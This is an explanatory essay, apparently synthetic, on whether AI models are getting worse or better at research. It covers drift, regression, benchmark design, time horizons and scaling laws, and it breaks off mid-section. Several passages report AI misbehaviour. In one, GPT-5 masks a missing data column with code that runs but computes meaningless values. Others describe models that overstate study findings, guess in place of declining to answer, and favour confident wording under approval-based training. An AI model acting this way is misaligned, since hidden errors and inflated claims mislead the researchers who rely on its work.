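# Whether AI systems are getting worse or better at research

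## What it means for an AI system to get worse

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on a huge body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have used these models to summarise papers, find sources, write analysis code and, more recently, run experiments and write them up. New versions appear every few months. Companies present each one as an improvement, but a fair number of users say it is worse, and specialists who measure AI disagree about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

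Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the word "worse". People use it when a service gets worse while keeping the same name (drift), when a new model does worse than its predecessor on the same task (regression), when models keep improving but more slowly (slowdown), and when AI research as a field yields fewer new ideas. They often confuse these meanings. For example, when a chatbot forgets a file it read ten minutes ago, users complain that AI has stopped improving.

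### The model and what surrounds it

Strictly speaking, the model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which stay fixed after training until the developer changes them. Almost nobody uses the model by itself. Through a website or an app, people use a served system, which consists of the model, the machines that run it, the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the settings that govern how long the model reasons before it answers, and any filters. The company can change all of this overnight without changing the name users see.

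Research tasks usually need more than a single answer. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, software executes it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command, until the task ends or the budget runs out. The software around the model, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions, is called the harness. A model with the same parameters can produce quite different work in different harnesses.

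Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows why the distinction matters. In spring 2026 users complained for weeks that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. Some suspected that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model to save money or computing power. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports this charge and the company's denial that it was diverting computing resources. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the trouble to three changes in the product. In early March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Later that month a bug began to delete the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. In April a new line in the system prompt tightly limited the length of the model's messages, and scores on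 one evaluation dropped by 3%. Anthropic had undone all three changes by April 20. They did not affect programmers who called the same models directly. This is the company's own account, but in it Anthropic concedes that the users were right. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also took it to mean that the problems were real and were in the harness, not the models.

### Four claims that can come apart

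If a doctoral student gives the same chatbot the week's new papers every Monday, with the same instructions, and from some Monday in March the summaries leave out the sample sizes, the chatbot has drifted. The Claude Code episode was also drift, as was the change in GPT-4's answers during 2023 that Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described. Drift can also improve a system's answers, and users can believe they see drift when none has occurred.

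A new AI model can regress on one task while improving on others. When Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, the score on a test of picking the right passage out of a very long text fell from 91.9% to 59.2%, while the score on ordinary computer tasks rose from 72.7% to 77.9%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports these figures in his review *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, believes the older model scored so well on the long-text test by reasoning at great length, in a way the newer one does not support. He still judged Opus 4.7 a substantial improvement overall. Some apparent regressions may also come from reusing old prompts. Anthropic warned at launch that these could now give unexpected results, because Opus 4.7 takes instructions literally where earlier models read them loosely.

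A slowdown is harder for users to notice than a decline. Suppose a checking tool catches 50 of 100 errors in a test manuscript one year, 70 the next and 80 the year after. The tool improved every year, but its yearly gain fell from 20 errors to 10. Neither a single bad answer nor a record score is evidence about whether progress has slowed.

The claim about new ideas concerns a field's output as a whole, not any particular system. A conference reviewer may receive twice as many submissions as a few years ago, all of them competent, and find that most are variations on the same few methods. The same worry about science as a whole is older than chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reviews the argument that ideas get harder to find as the stock of knowledge grows. It also covers the replies that ideas are becoming easier to produce, that the measurements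 are flawed, or that research has become less disruptive without becoming less efficient. It cites an analysis of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, in which scientists who worked with AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63% with AI adoption. Productive scientists may take up AI sooner, so the first two figures don't show how much AI helped them. None of the three figures is specific to AI research.

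*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) suggests that researchers who rely on similar models, with similar training data, could converge on the same framings and baselines. This is more a warning than a measurement. It could happen even if AI research acceleration, the factor by which the use of AI raises the pace of AI development, is high, because a field can move faster while exploring less.

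Some of the four claims can be true while others are false or unsettled, as they were on April 16, 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 that day with its drop in long-text retrieval, which is a regression on that task. The company also added the new word limits to Claude Code, and people still using Opus 4.6 got poorer code until Anthropic removed the limits, which is drift. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published the same day by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found progress speeding up on three of its four measures, so there was no slowdown, at least in the programming and mathematics that those three mostly cover. None of this showed whether AI researchers were having fewer new ideas.

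### Right, wrong and declined

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. Its best-known weakness is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data included the questions or answers, so a high score may reflect memorization. A single benchmark also yields several scores, and one can improve while another gets worse.

This matters most for hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement or a nonexistent source as fact. A model that lacks the answer to a question can hallucinate one or say that it doesn't know. A plain accuracy score treats these two outcomes the same, because it counts only correct answers. The invented example below compares two models on 100 questions.

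| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Declined | 30 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Wrong share of answers given | 14% (10 of 70) | 21% (20 of 95) |
| Wrong share of questions not answered correctly | 25% (10 of 40) | 80% (20 of 25) |

The new model answers 75% of questions correctly, up from 60%, but it also answers 20% wrongly, up from 10%. Whether it is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, then over 100 questions the old model scores 60 − 10c and the new one 75 − 20c, so the new model is better only when c is below 1.5. It suits someone who is brainstorming and loses little from a false lead, but the old model is better for someone who would need ten right answers to make up for one wrong one.

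Real pairs of models differ in this way, though the newer one isn't always worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The newer model is slightly worse on accuracy alone, but it scores higher if a right answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04.

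The last row of the table addresses a common misreading. In April, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on its factual benchmark, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to roughly 37 in 100, not 86. The figure also does not describe the current frontier, since a later listing of the same test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%.

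### Two yardsticks of progress

Once the best models get nearly everything on a benchmark right, their scores have little room to rise, so tracking progress over a long period requires another measure. Much of the argument about how fast AI is progressing relies on two measures built for this purpose.

The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Its staff have assembled about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they estimate how long each takes a skilled human, in most cases by hiring people to do it against the clock. An agent then attempts every task several times. It succeeds more often on the short ones, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

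p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and b is the steepness. A larger b means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) writes the same curve with logarithms and derives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/b). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a typical steepness of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which corresponds to a b of about 0.87 and makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

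Because h and b can change separately, a new model can be better than an old one on long tasks and worse on short ones. In another invented example, the old model has h = 2 hours and b = 1.2, and the new one has h = 3 hours and b = 0.7. The 50% horizon grows by half, but the 80% horizon drops from 38 minutes to 25, and the old model is more likely to succeed on any task shorter than about 68 minutes.

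METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a skilled newcomer, such as a freelance contractor who has never seen the project. The agent itself is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also differs between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

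The estimates are also imprecise. The choice of tasks alone can change an estimate by a factor of two in either direction, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% even though the models had not changed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is Epoch AI's single score per model, combined from many benchmarks. Epoch AI likens it to the Elo rating of a chess player. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values that best fit all the known results under the formula

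expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two values set the scale for everything else.

A slowdown on one benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that capability is growing more slowly, because benchmarks differ in slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty on the ECI scale. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, less than half the gain in score for the same gain in capability. A combined index can also hide a decline, since a model can fall badly on one benchmark, rise on several others, and end up with a higher ECI.

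### Who holds which view

James Zou of Stanford University co-authored the 2023 study most often cited for drift, but he declines to say whether GPT-4 became better or worse overall. Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng, whose work was covered in *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, hold that users have become harder to please. On errors, UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* cites an analysis by Owen Quinn of Stanford, which found that many known faults are fading in newer models. It also cites Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who warns that invented references in scientific papers are still increasing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is among the best-known people arguing that progress is slowing, while Epoch AI's analysts are among those who think it is speeding up. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer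 scientists at Princeton, accept that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify. Their position is in the title of AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. "Open-ended" here means that someone has to choose the method and no reference answer exists.

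## The case that newer models are worse at some research tasks

People who hold this view argue that as developers made their models more fluent and helpful, the models became less likely to keep a qualification, report that something is missing or decline a question. Hardly any of them think that AI has declined across the board. In research, these changes can do more harm than a drop in raw ability, because a summary that leaves out "in this trial" or a script that runs on the wrong column looks finished, and the reader has no particular reason to check it.

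### Summaries that claim more than the paper

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), published in Royal Society Open Science, provides the main evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The four older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2. The six newer ones, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as Nature. Three of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles.

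The researchers compared the results stated in each summary with those in the original. They counted a text as generalised if it presented a finding as true of a whole category without a number ("parental warmth is protective"), put the finding in the present tense, which makes one sample's result read as a general fact, or turned a description into a recommendation. In one of the medical abstracts, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and the conclusion it was summarising did not mention safety.

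Two specialists coded the texts. A third researcher recoded 100 of them without knowing where each text came from. Agreement was high, with kappa values (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.79 and 0.95.

Some abstracts already contain a generalised conclusion, so the table shows how many more of each model's summaries contain one after a plain request to summarise. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, an excess of 45.

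| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 14; GPT-4 Turbo: 30 | ChatGPT-4o: 45; ChatGPT-4.5: 21 |
| Meta | LLaMA 2: 31 | LLaMA 3.3: 69 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2: −1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 11; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 20 |
| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek: 26 |

ChatGPT-4.5 clearly breaks the pattern. Peters and Chin-Yee also treat Claude as an exception, because none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts, and they recommend it for summarising science. Claude's level was low, but it rose from −1 to 11 to 20, the same direction as the other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one summary short of ChatGPT-4.5, which the researchers list among the six models that overgeneralise. That listing is doubtful, because the p-value for ChatGPT-4.5 was 0.047 and they had set a significance threshold of 0.025 for this analysis.

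The study compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise new studies for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely" and applied it to LLaMA as well, but the comparison covered only 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when events are common. LLaMA 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39 against the abstracts, although its count went from 20 to 89, less than five times as many.

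A prompt telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's excess rose from 26 to 67 and ChatGPT-4o's from 45 to 60, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. The researchers compare the increase to how people who try not to think of something think of it more, but add that nobody has tested the idea on models. A prompt to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, did help. The odds were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings* reported "inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases". That figure is the worst result in the study, from LLaMA 3.3 under the accuracy prompt, and it measures broadened claims, which are not necessarily false.

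### How much of the trend is real

The older and newer models did not always run under the same conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee ran the older ones on the medical abstracts through an API, at a temperature of 0.7. They reached most of the newer ones through public websites, with settings the companies don't fully disclose. Some of the apparent regression could come from how the models were served rather than from the models themselves.

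Two comparisons avoid this problem. The researchers ran both LLaMA models through the programming interface at the same temperature, and the excess more than doubled. For the full articles, they used the ChatGPT website for both GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o. Compared with the original articles, the odds ratio was between about 4.5 and 9 for GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds, and about 24 for ChatGPT-4o, with wide margins of error. GPT-4 Turbo's ratio was only 2.8 through the programming interface, so the method of access did affect the result, though apparently by less than the change of model.

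Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, questions the study's standard of comparison itself. He argues that abstracts are among the most cautious passages scientists write, and that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. In his view, the study measures how closely a summary follows the text, so it cannot distinguish exaggeration from the ordinary inferences researchers make in their own discussion sections.

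He is right that the study did not check whether any broader claim was true, as the paper acknowledges. But his picture of abstracts may not hold in medicine, where most of the data came from. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open model from OpenAI to rate how strongly papers state their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to state the result more strongly than discussions did. So a summary that goes beyond a medical abstract probably goes even further beyond the discussion. These ratings call for some caution because a language model produced them.

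The objection also casts more doubt on how often models drop the limits on a study's findings than on whether newer models do it more. LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3 were judged by the same standard, and the newer model dropped far more of the limits. Someone who wants a readable gist may not mind, but a doctor deciding whether a trial applies to a particular patient needs those limits. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) also found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unqualified statements differently.

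Developers have since replaced all ten models, and no one appears to have repeated the study on their successors. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overgeneralisations did not reliably appear. He used a single article, the one by Peters and Chin-Yee, and calls his check anecdotal.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest thing to a current test. It examines longer work, in the form of research reports that seven AI systems wrote from many sources. The paper uses "smoothing" to mean stating a conclusion more firmly or broadly than the cited documents allow. Its software extracts a report's main conclusions, then uses one agent to search the cited documents for supporting evidence and another to search for anything that limits or contradicts each claim. It groups the findings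 by the aspect of the claim they concern, so that evidence on the same point can be compared. An automated judge then scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the paper treats a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

On the largest of Singha Roy and colleagues' four question sets, 27% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached that level, compared with 51% or 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. So the problem has not gone away, and Claude no longer has the advantage it had in 2025, at least on this different and harder task. But the study included no older generation of models from the same companies, so it can't show whether the problem is growing.

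It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 2025 result as a finding about AI in general, though this kind of mistake is common. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a bibliometric audit of papers that evaluate AI, found that 52.5% of abstracts stretch a finding about a particular model into a claim about the whole class of models.

### Code that runs and is wrong

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, made a similar argument about programming in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. He thought the quality of the main models levelled off during 2025 and then began to decline, and he sometimes went back to older versions. Older coding assistants mostly failed visibly, with a syntax error or a crash, but he worried about code that runs without errors and gives the wrong result.

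Twiss built a small test of this. A short Python program loads a table and is meant to add 1 to every value in a column called "index_value", but the table has no such column, so the program stops with an error. He gave the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and told them to fix it and return only finished code. No code can fix it, because the data are missing. A useful reply would point this out or help the user discover it.

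In nine of its ten attempts, GPT-4 either explained that the column was probably missing or added a check that would expose the problem. GPT-4.1 printed a list of the table's actual columns, also nine times out of ten. GPT-5 added 1 to the row numbers every time, so the program ran without an error and filled a new column with meaningless numbers. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), a short summary of the article, describes the same split, with older models revealing the missing column or adding defensive checks.

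If the missing column held patients' body weights, a script with GPT-5's fix would calculate doses from each patient's position in the file, and a later statistical analysis would still return a coefficient and a p-value.

Each model had ten attempts, and GPT-5 hid the fault in all of them. If it had been equally likely to expose the fault or hide it, that would happen about once in a thousand times, so ten attempts are enough to suggest that it tended to hide this fault. But all the attempts used the same task, so the results show how GPT-5 handled one missing column and little about how often it hides faults in ordinary work.

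Twiss's instruction also complicates the comparison. He asked for code without commentary, so GPT-4 disobeyed him when it explained the problem in words. A newer model that follows instructions more strictly will look worse on a test where the best answer breaks them. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 returned only code and still exposed the fault.

Twiss guesses that the cause is how coding assistants are trained. They learn partly from whether users accept their suggestions, and as more beginners began to use them, more people accepted code simply because it ran. Training on that signal rewards an assistant for hiding errors.

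Some industry data fit his account. In *AI-Assisted Coding*, flamehaven cites data from GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis software, showing a 47% rise in code that suppresses an error without fixing its cause. This figure is secondhand and comes from a vendor. It also doesn't isolate the effect of model versions. The share of such code could rise because programmers now use AI for more of their code, even if no model had become worse.

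### What training rewards

Twiss's guess is a version of a more general argument about approval. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Roughly, the model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted approval.

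Suppose a rater sees two summaries of the dulaglutide trial. One gives the dose, the placebo and the 26-week duration, and the other just calls the drug effective and safe. A rater who hasn't read the paper can't see that the second summary claims more than the trial showed, and may well find it clearer. After thousands of choices like this, the reward model predicts approval partly from confident wording. Further training then makes the AI system's summaries more confident in general, including those of papers no rater saw.

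Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this as one reason why newer models overgeneralised more. They also mention catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a model learned earlier. They tested neither idea. As indirect support for the approval explanation, they point to ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview and which overgeneralised less than most of the newer models, but a single model is weak evidence. Anthropic also trains Claude partly on human preferences, and Claude stayed closest to the abstracts, so this kind of training doesn't inevitably produce inflated summaries.

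Models are also agreeable when they propose and judge hypotheses. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own preprints. Every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, far less often than humans did. When models acted as judges, their ratings bunched in the upper-middle of the scale, so they seldom clearly rejected weak ideas. All the models shared this fault, so it isn't evidence that newer models are worse. Reasoning models, the more advanced kind, did better on another measure. Their hypotheses were as diverse as those of human authors, while models without a reasoning stage converged on similar ones.

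The other proposed mechanism is about scoring, and needs no human raters. Suppose again that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k. A model that has probability p of being right can expect this many points if it answers:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining scores 0, a model with probability p of being right should answer only when p > k/(1 + k). That threshold is 75% when a wrong answer loses 3 points and 90% when it loses 9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so the model should always guess.

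Most benchmarks don't deduct points for wrong answers. A hypothetical model might know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about 4 more right and 36 wrong, and its accuracy rises to 64%. If the benchmark deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the same guesses would lower its score from 60 to −44. A developer who chooses between two versions of a model by accuracy will choose the one that guesses.

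Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors argue that this is a large part of why hallucinations persist. They want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate public rankings, and think that adding more hallucination tests would not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to tests in which one language model grades another, because such graders can make the problem worse. It also points out that models' confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. The 75% rule helps only if a model that is "75% sure" is right about three times in four.

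Both mechanisms explain why overconfidence would persist, but they explain less well why it would grow. Newer models would be worse only if developers optimized harder for approval or accuracy scores with each generation and didn't correct for the side effects. Peters and Chin-Yee cite a 2024 study in Nature that fits this pattern. In it, earlier models more often avoided hard questions, while larger, more instructable ones more often gave authoritative but flawed answers. Developers can also encourage models to decline questions, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-thinking-mini, which does so far more often than its predecessor.

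### One score down, the average up

Companies sometimes document regressions in their own releases. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 was worse than Opus 4.6 at retrieving information from long texts, though it improved on most other tests. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was stronger than o1 at mathematics and programming but hallucinated more on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The share of right answers rose from 47% to 59%, while the hallucination rate rose from 16% to 33%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

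A single case of a newer model doing worse at a research task refutes the claim that newer models are better at everything. It also gives a laboratory a reason to rerun its own tests before switching models, since a model with a higher average score may still do worse on the task the laboratory depends on.

Such cases are much weaker evidence of a general decline, because a long list of scores will nearly always contain some that fell. If an upgrade leaves 20 abilities unchanged and each test has some random error, about ten scores will come out lower. The fall in Opus 4.7's retrieval score is far too large to be random error, though the change in how the model reasons may account for part of it.

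People also notice and publish the failures that surprise them, but rarely write about successes such as a new model correctly reporting a missing column. Anecdotes therefore can't establish how often upgrades make things worse, however many are collected. Owen Quinn of Stanford came closer by rerunning a whole list of known faults on newer models, because the list was fixed before anyone saw how those models performed. However, a list of old faults leaves out any that the new models introduced.

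## The case that progress is slowing

People who expect a slowdown mostly accept that newer models are better than older ones. They argue that each further gain takes several times as much computing power as the last, and that AI companies can't multiply their spending forever. The claim about computing power is based on a well-measured pattern in how language models learn, but the limit on spending is a forecast, and people have announced the slowdown too early at least twice.

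### What ten times the compute buys

Developers use a measure called loss to track how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, averaged over text it did not see in training. At a loss of 3.0, the model typically gives the right piece a probability of about 5%, compared with about 7% at a loss of 2.67.

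Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls as a power of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%, which is a smaller amount at ten times the price. From an invented starting loss of 3.0, it goes like this:

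| Compute | Loss | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 |

Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the curve in the range they tested, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero, since no model can predict every word someone will write next. Later versions of the formula therefore add a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the formula as L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the floor, A is a constant and α is the exponent. It treats the formula as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. If half of the 3.0 loss in the example were floor, ten times the compute would lower the total loss by only about 5%.

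The exponent is also uncertain because it depends on how the curve is fitted. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports 0.044 from a fit without a floor and 0.065 from a fit with one, on the same data. A fit that lets the slope change gives 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. At 0.032, ten times the compute gives a 7% reduction.

None of this amounts to a slowdown as long as spending keeps multiplying. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that money pays for running models rather than training them. But if training compute grew fourfold a year, the loss would fall by about 7% a year with an exponent of 0.05.

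*Slowdown After 2028* argues that unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, training compute will grow three to four times more slowly than it does now. It would then take another 20 to 25 years to match the scaling of the roughly six years following ChatGPT's release. The supply of natural text also runs out around 2029.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that effective compute can grow even if AI's share of the economy doesn't. Better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 each year, and better hardware multiplies it by another 1.4, which together amount to a tenfold increase every 1.6 years. That would lessen the slowdown, provided that algorithms keep improving at that rate when researchers have less new hardware to experiment on.

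### From loss to ability

The loss is an average over all the text in a sample, and most of that text has little to do with research. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting commas and place names. Putting the wrong sign in a statistical formula barely changes the average.

On long tasks, however, small improvements in accuracy per step can make a model much more useful. Suppose an analysis takes 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such analyses correctly. At 99.5% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%.

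The power law is good evidence that further improvements in prediction take more and more resources, but much weaker evidence about how well models do the tasks a scientist would give them. Developers also train models further after they have learned to predict text, and this later training can add abilities that the power law doesn't describe.

### The scares of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, reports spread that larger training runs had disappointed the companies that paid for them. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay on the debate, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and probably the most notable champion of scaling, who told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. The essay nonetheless calls it premature to say that scaling is over.

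Reasoning models were already arriving. OpenAI's o1 and o3 wrote out long chains of reasoning before they answered, and they did far better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast covers AI, described how quickly the mood had changed. By January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying the company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do.

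Later in 2025, opinion shifted again, this time towards the view that progress was slowing. Many people in the industry had hoped that training on problems with checkable answers would also make models better at messier work, but it mostly didn't. The models got much better at mathematics and code, but they still could not book a flight or organise an event. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, the view spread among journalists and academics that it was a massive failure and that progress had more or less stopped.

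On the Epoch Capabilities Index, though, GPT-5 was in line with a trend that had been rising faster since 2024. In early February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and experts began to shorten their forecasts again. In an update that month, 80,000 Hours judged that opinion had probably swung too far in both directions, and that nobody yet knew whether underlying progress had sped up.

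Both times, people who saw one source of gains running out concluded that progress as a whole was ending, but the models that followed were clearly better. Those are only two cases, though. The podcast's host acknowledged that everyone is guessing whether companies will find another input to multiply, as they always have so far. In the February update, the host still knew of no new one and thought it more likely that many small improvements were adding up.

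### Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus restated the sceptical case in May 2026, after METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 16 hours on its time-horizon chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objects that a model has to succeed only half the time to reach this figure. "50% is a low bar," he writes, arguing that reliability has been the key problem with generative AI. The chart also covers only software tasks. Citing a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, he adds that Mythos is not far off the existing trend on the broader Epoch index.

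Marcus is right that a 50% success rate is a poor standard for most work. An analyst who has to check every result in full may save little time with a tool that fails on half of them. But this objection is about how capable models are now, rather than how fast they are improving. If success falls off with task length as steeply as before, the 80% horizon stays a constant fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two double together. Marcus himself says that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape. A model that lands on a rising trend line is evidence against a sudden leap, as he intends, but also against a slowdown.

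His more useful claim is that much of the recent advance comes from tools around the model, such as code interpreters and software that verifies answers. An agent that runs its own script gets automatic feedback when a test fails, but an agent that writes a literature review gets none. If he is right, progress could continue in programming and mathematics but stall in research where software cannot check the answers. The failure of reasoning training to spread in 2025 fits that prediction.

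Marcus also compares the extrapolations to expecting a baby that has doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. He suggests that energy or chips may run short, and that some problems may not be solvable with present methods at all. Hardly anyone disputes that exponential growth eventually stops. In a February 2025 reply, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Benjamin Todd agreed that scaling would run out at some point but said it clearly hadn't yet. The baby comparison doesn't indicate when growth will stop, so it can't settle that disagreement.

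Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, holds that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, these models could still get better every few months at cleaning data or finding papers, since neither task needs human-level intelligence. His view would imply slower progress in research tools only if those tools were already close to the limit of what language models can do, and that needs separate evidence.

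### Ord's arithmetic

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, has made the most detailed case that progress is slowing. He accepts that reasoning models were a real advance, but asks what resources developers used to achieve it.

AI companies had two new ways to spend compute. One was reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, software checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The other was inference compute, which means letting the model write more reasoning each time someone uses it. A company pays for training once but for inference with every question.

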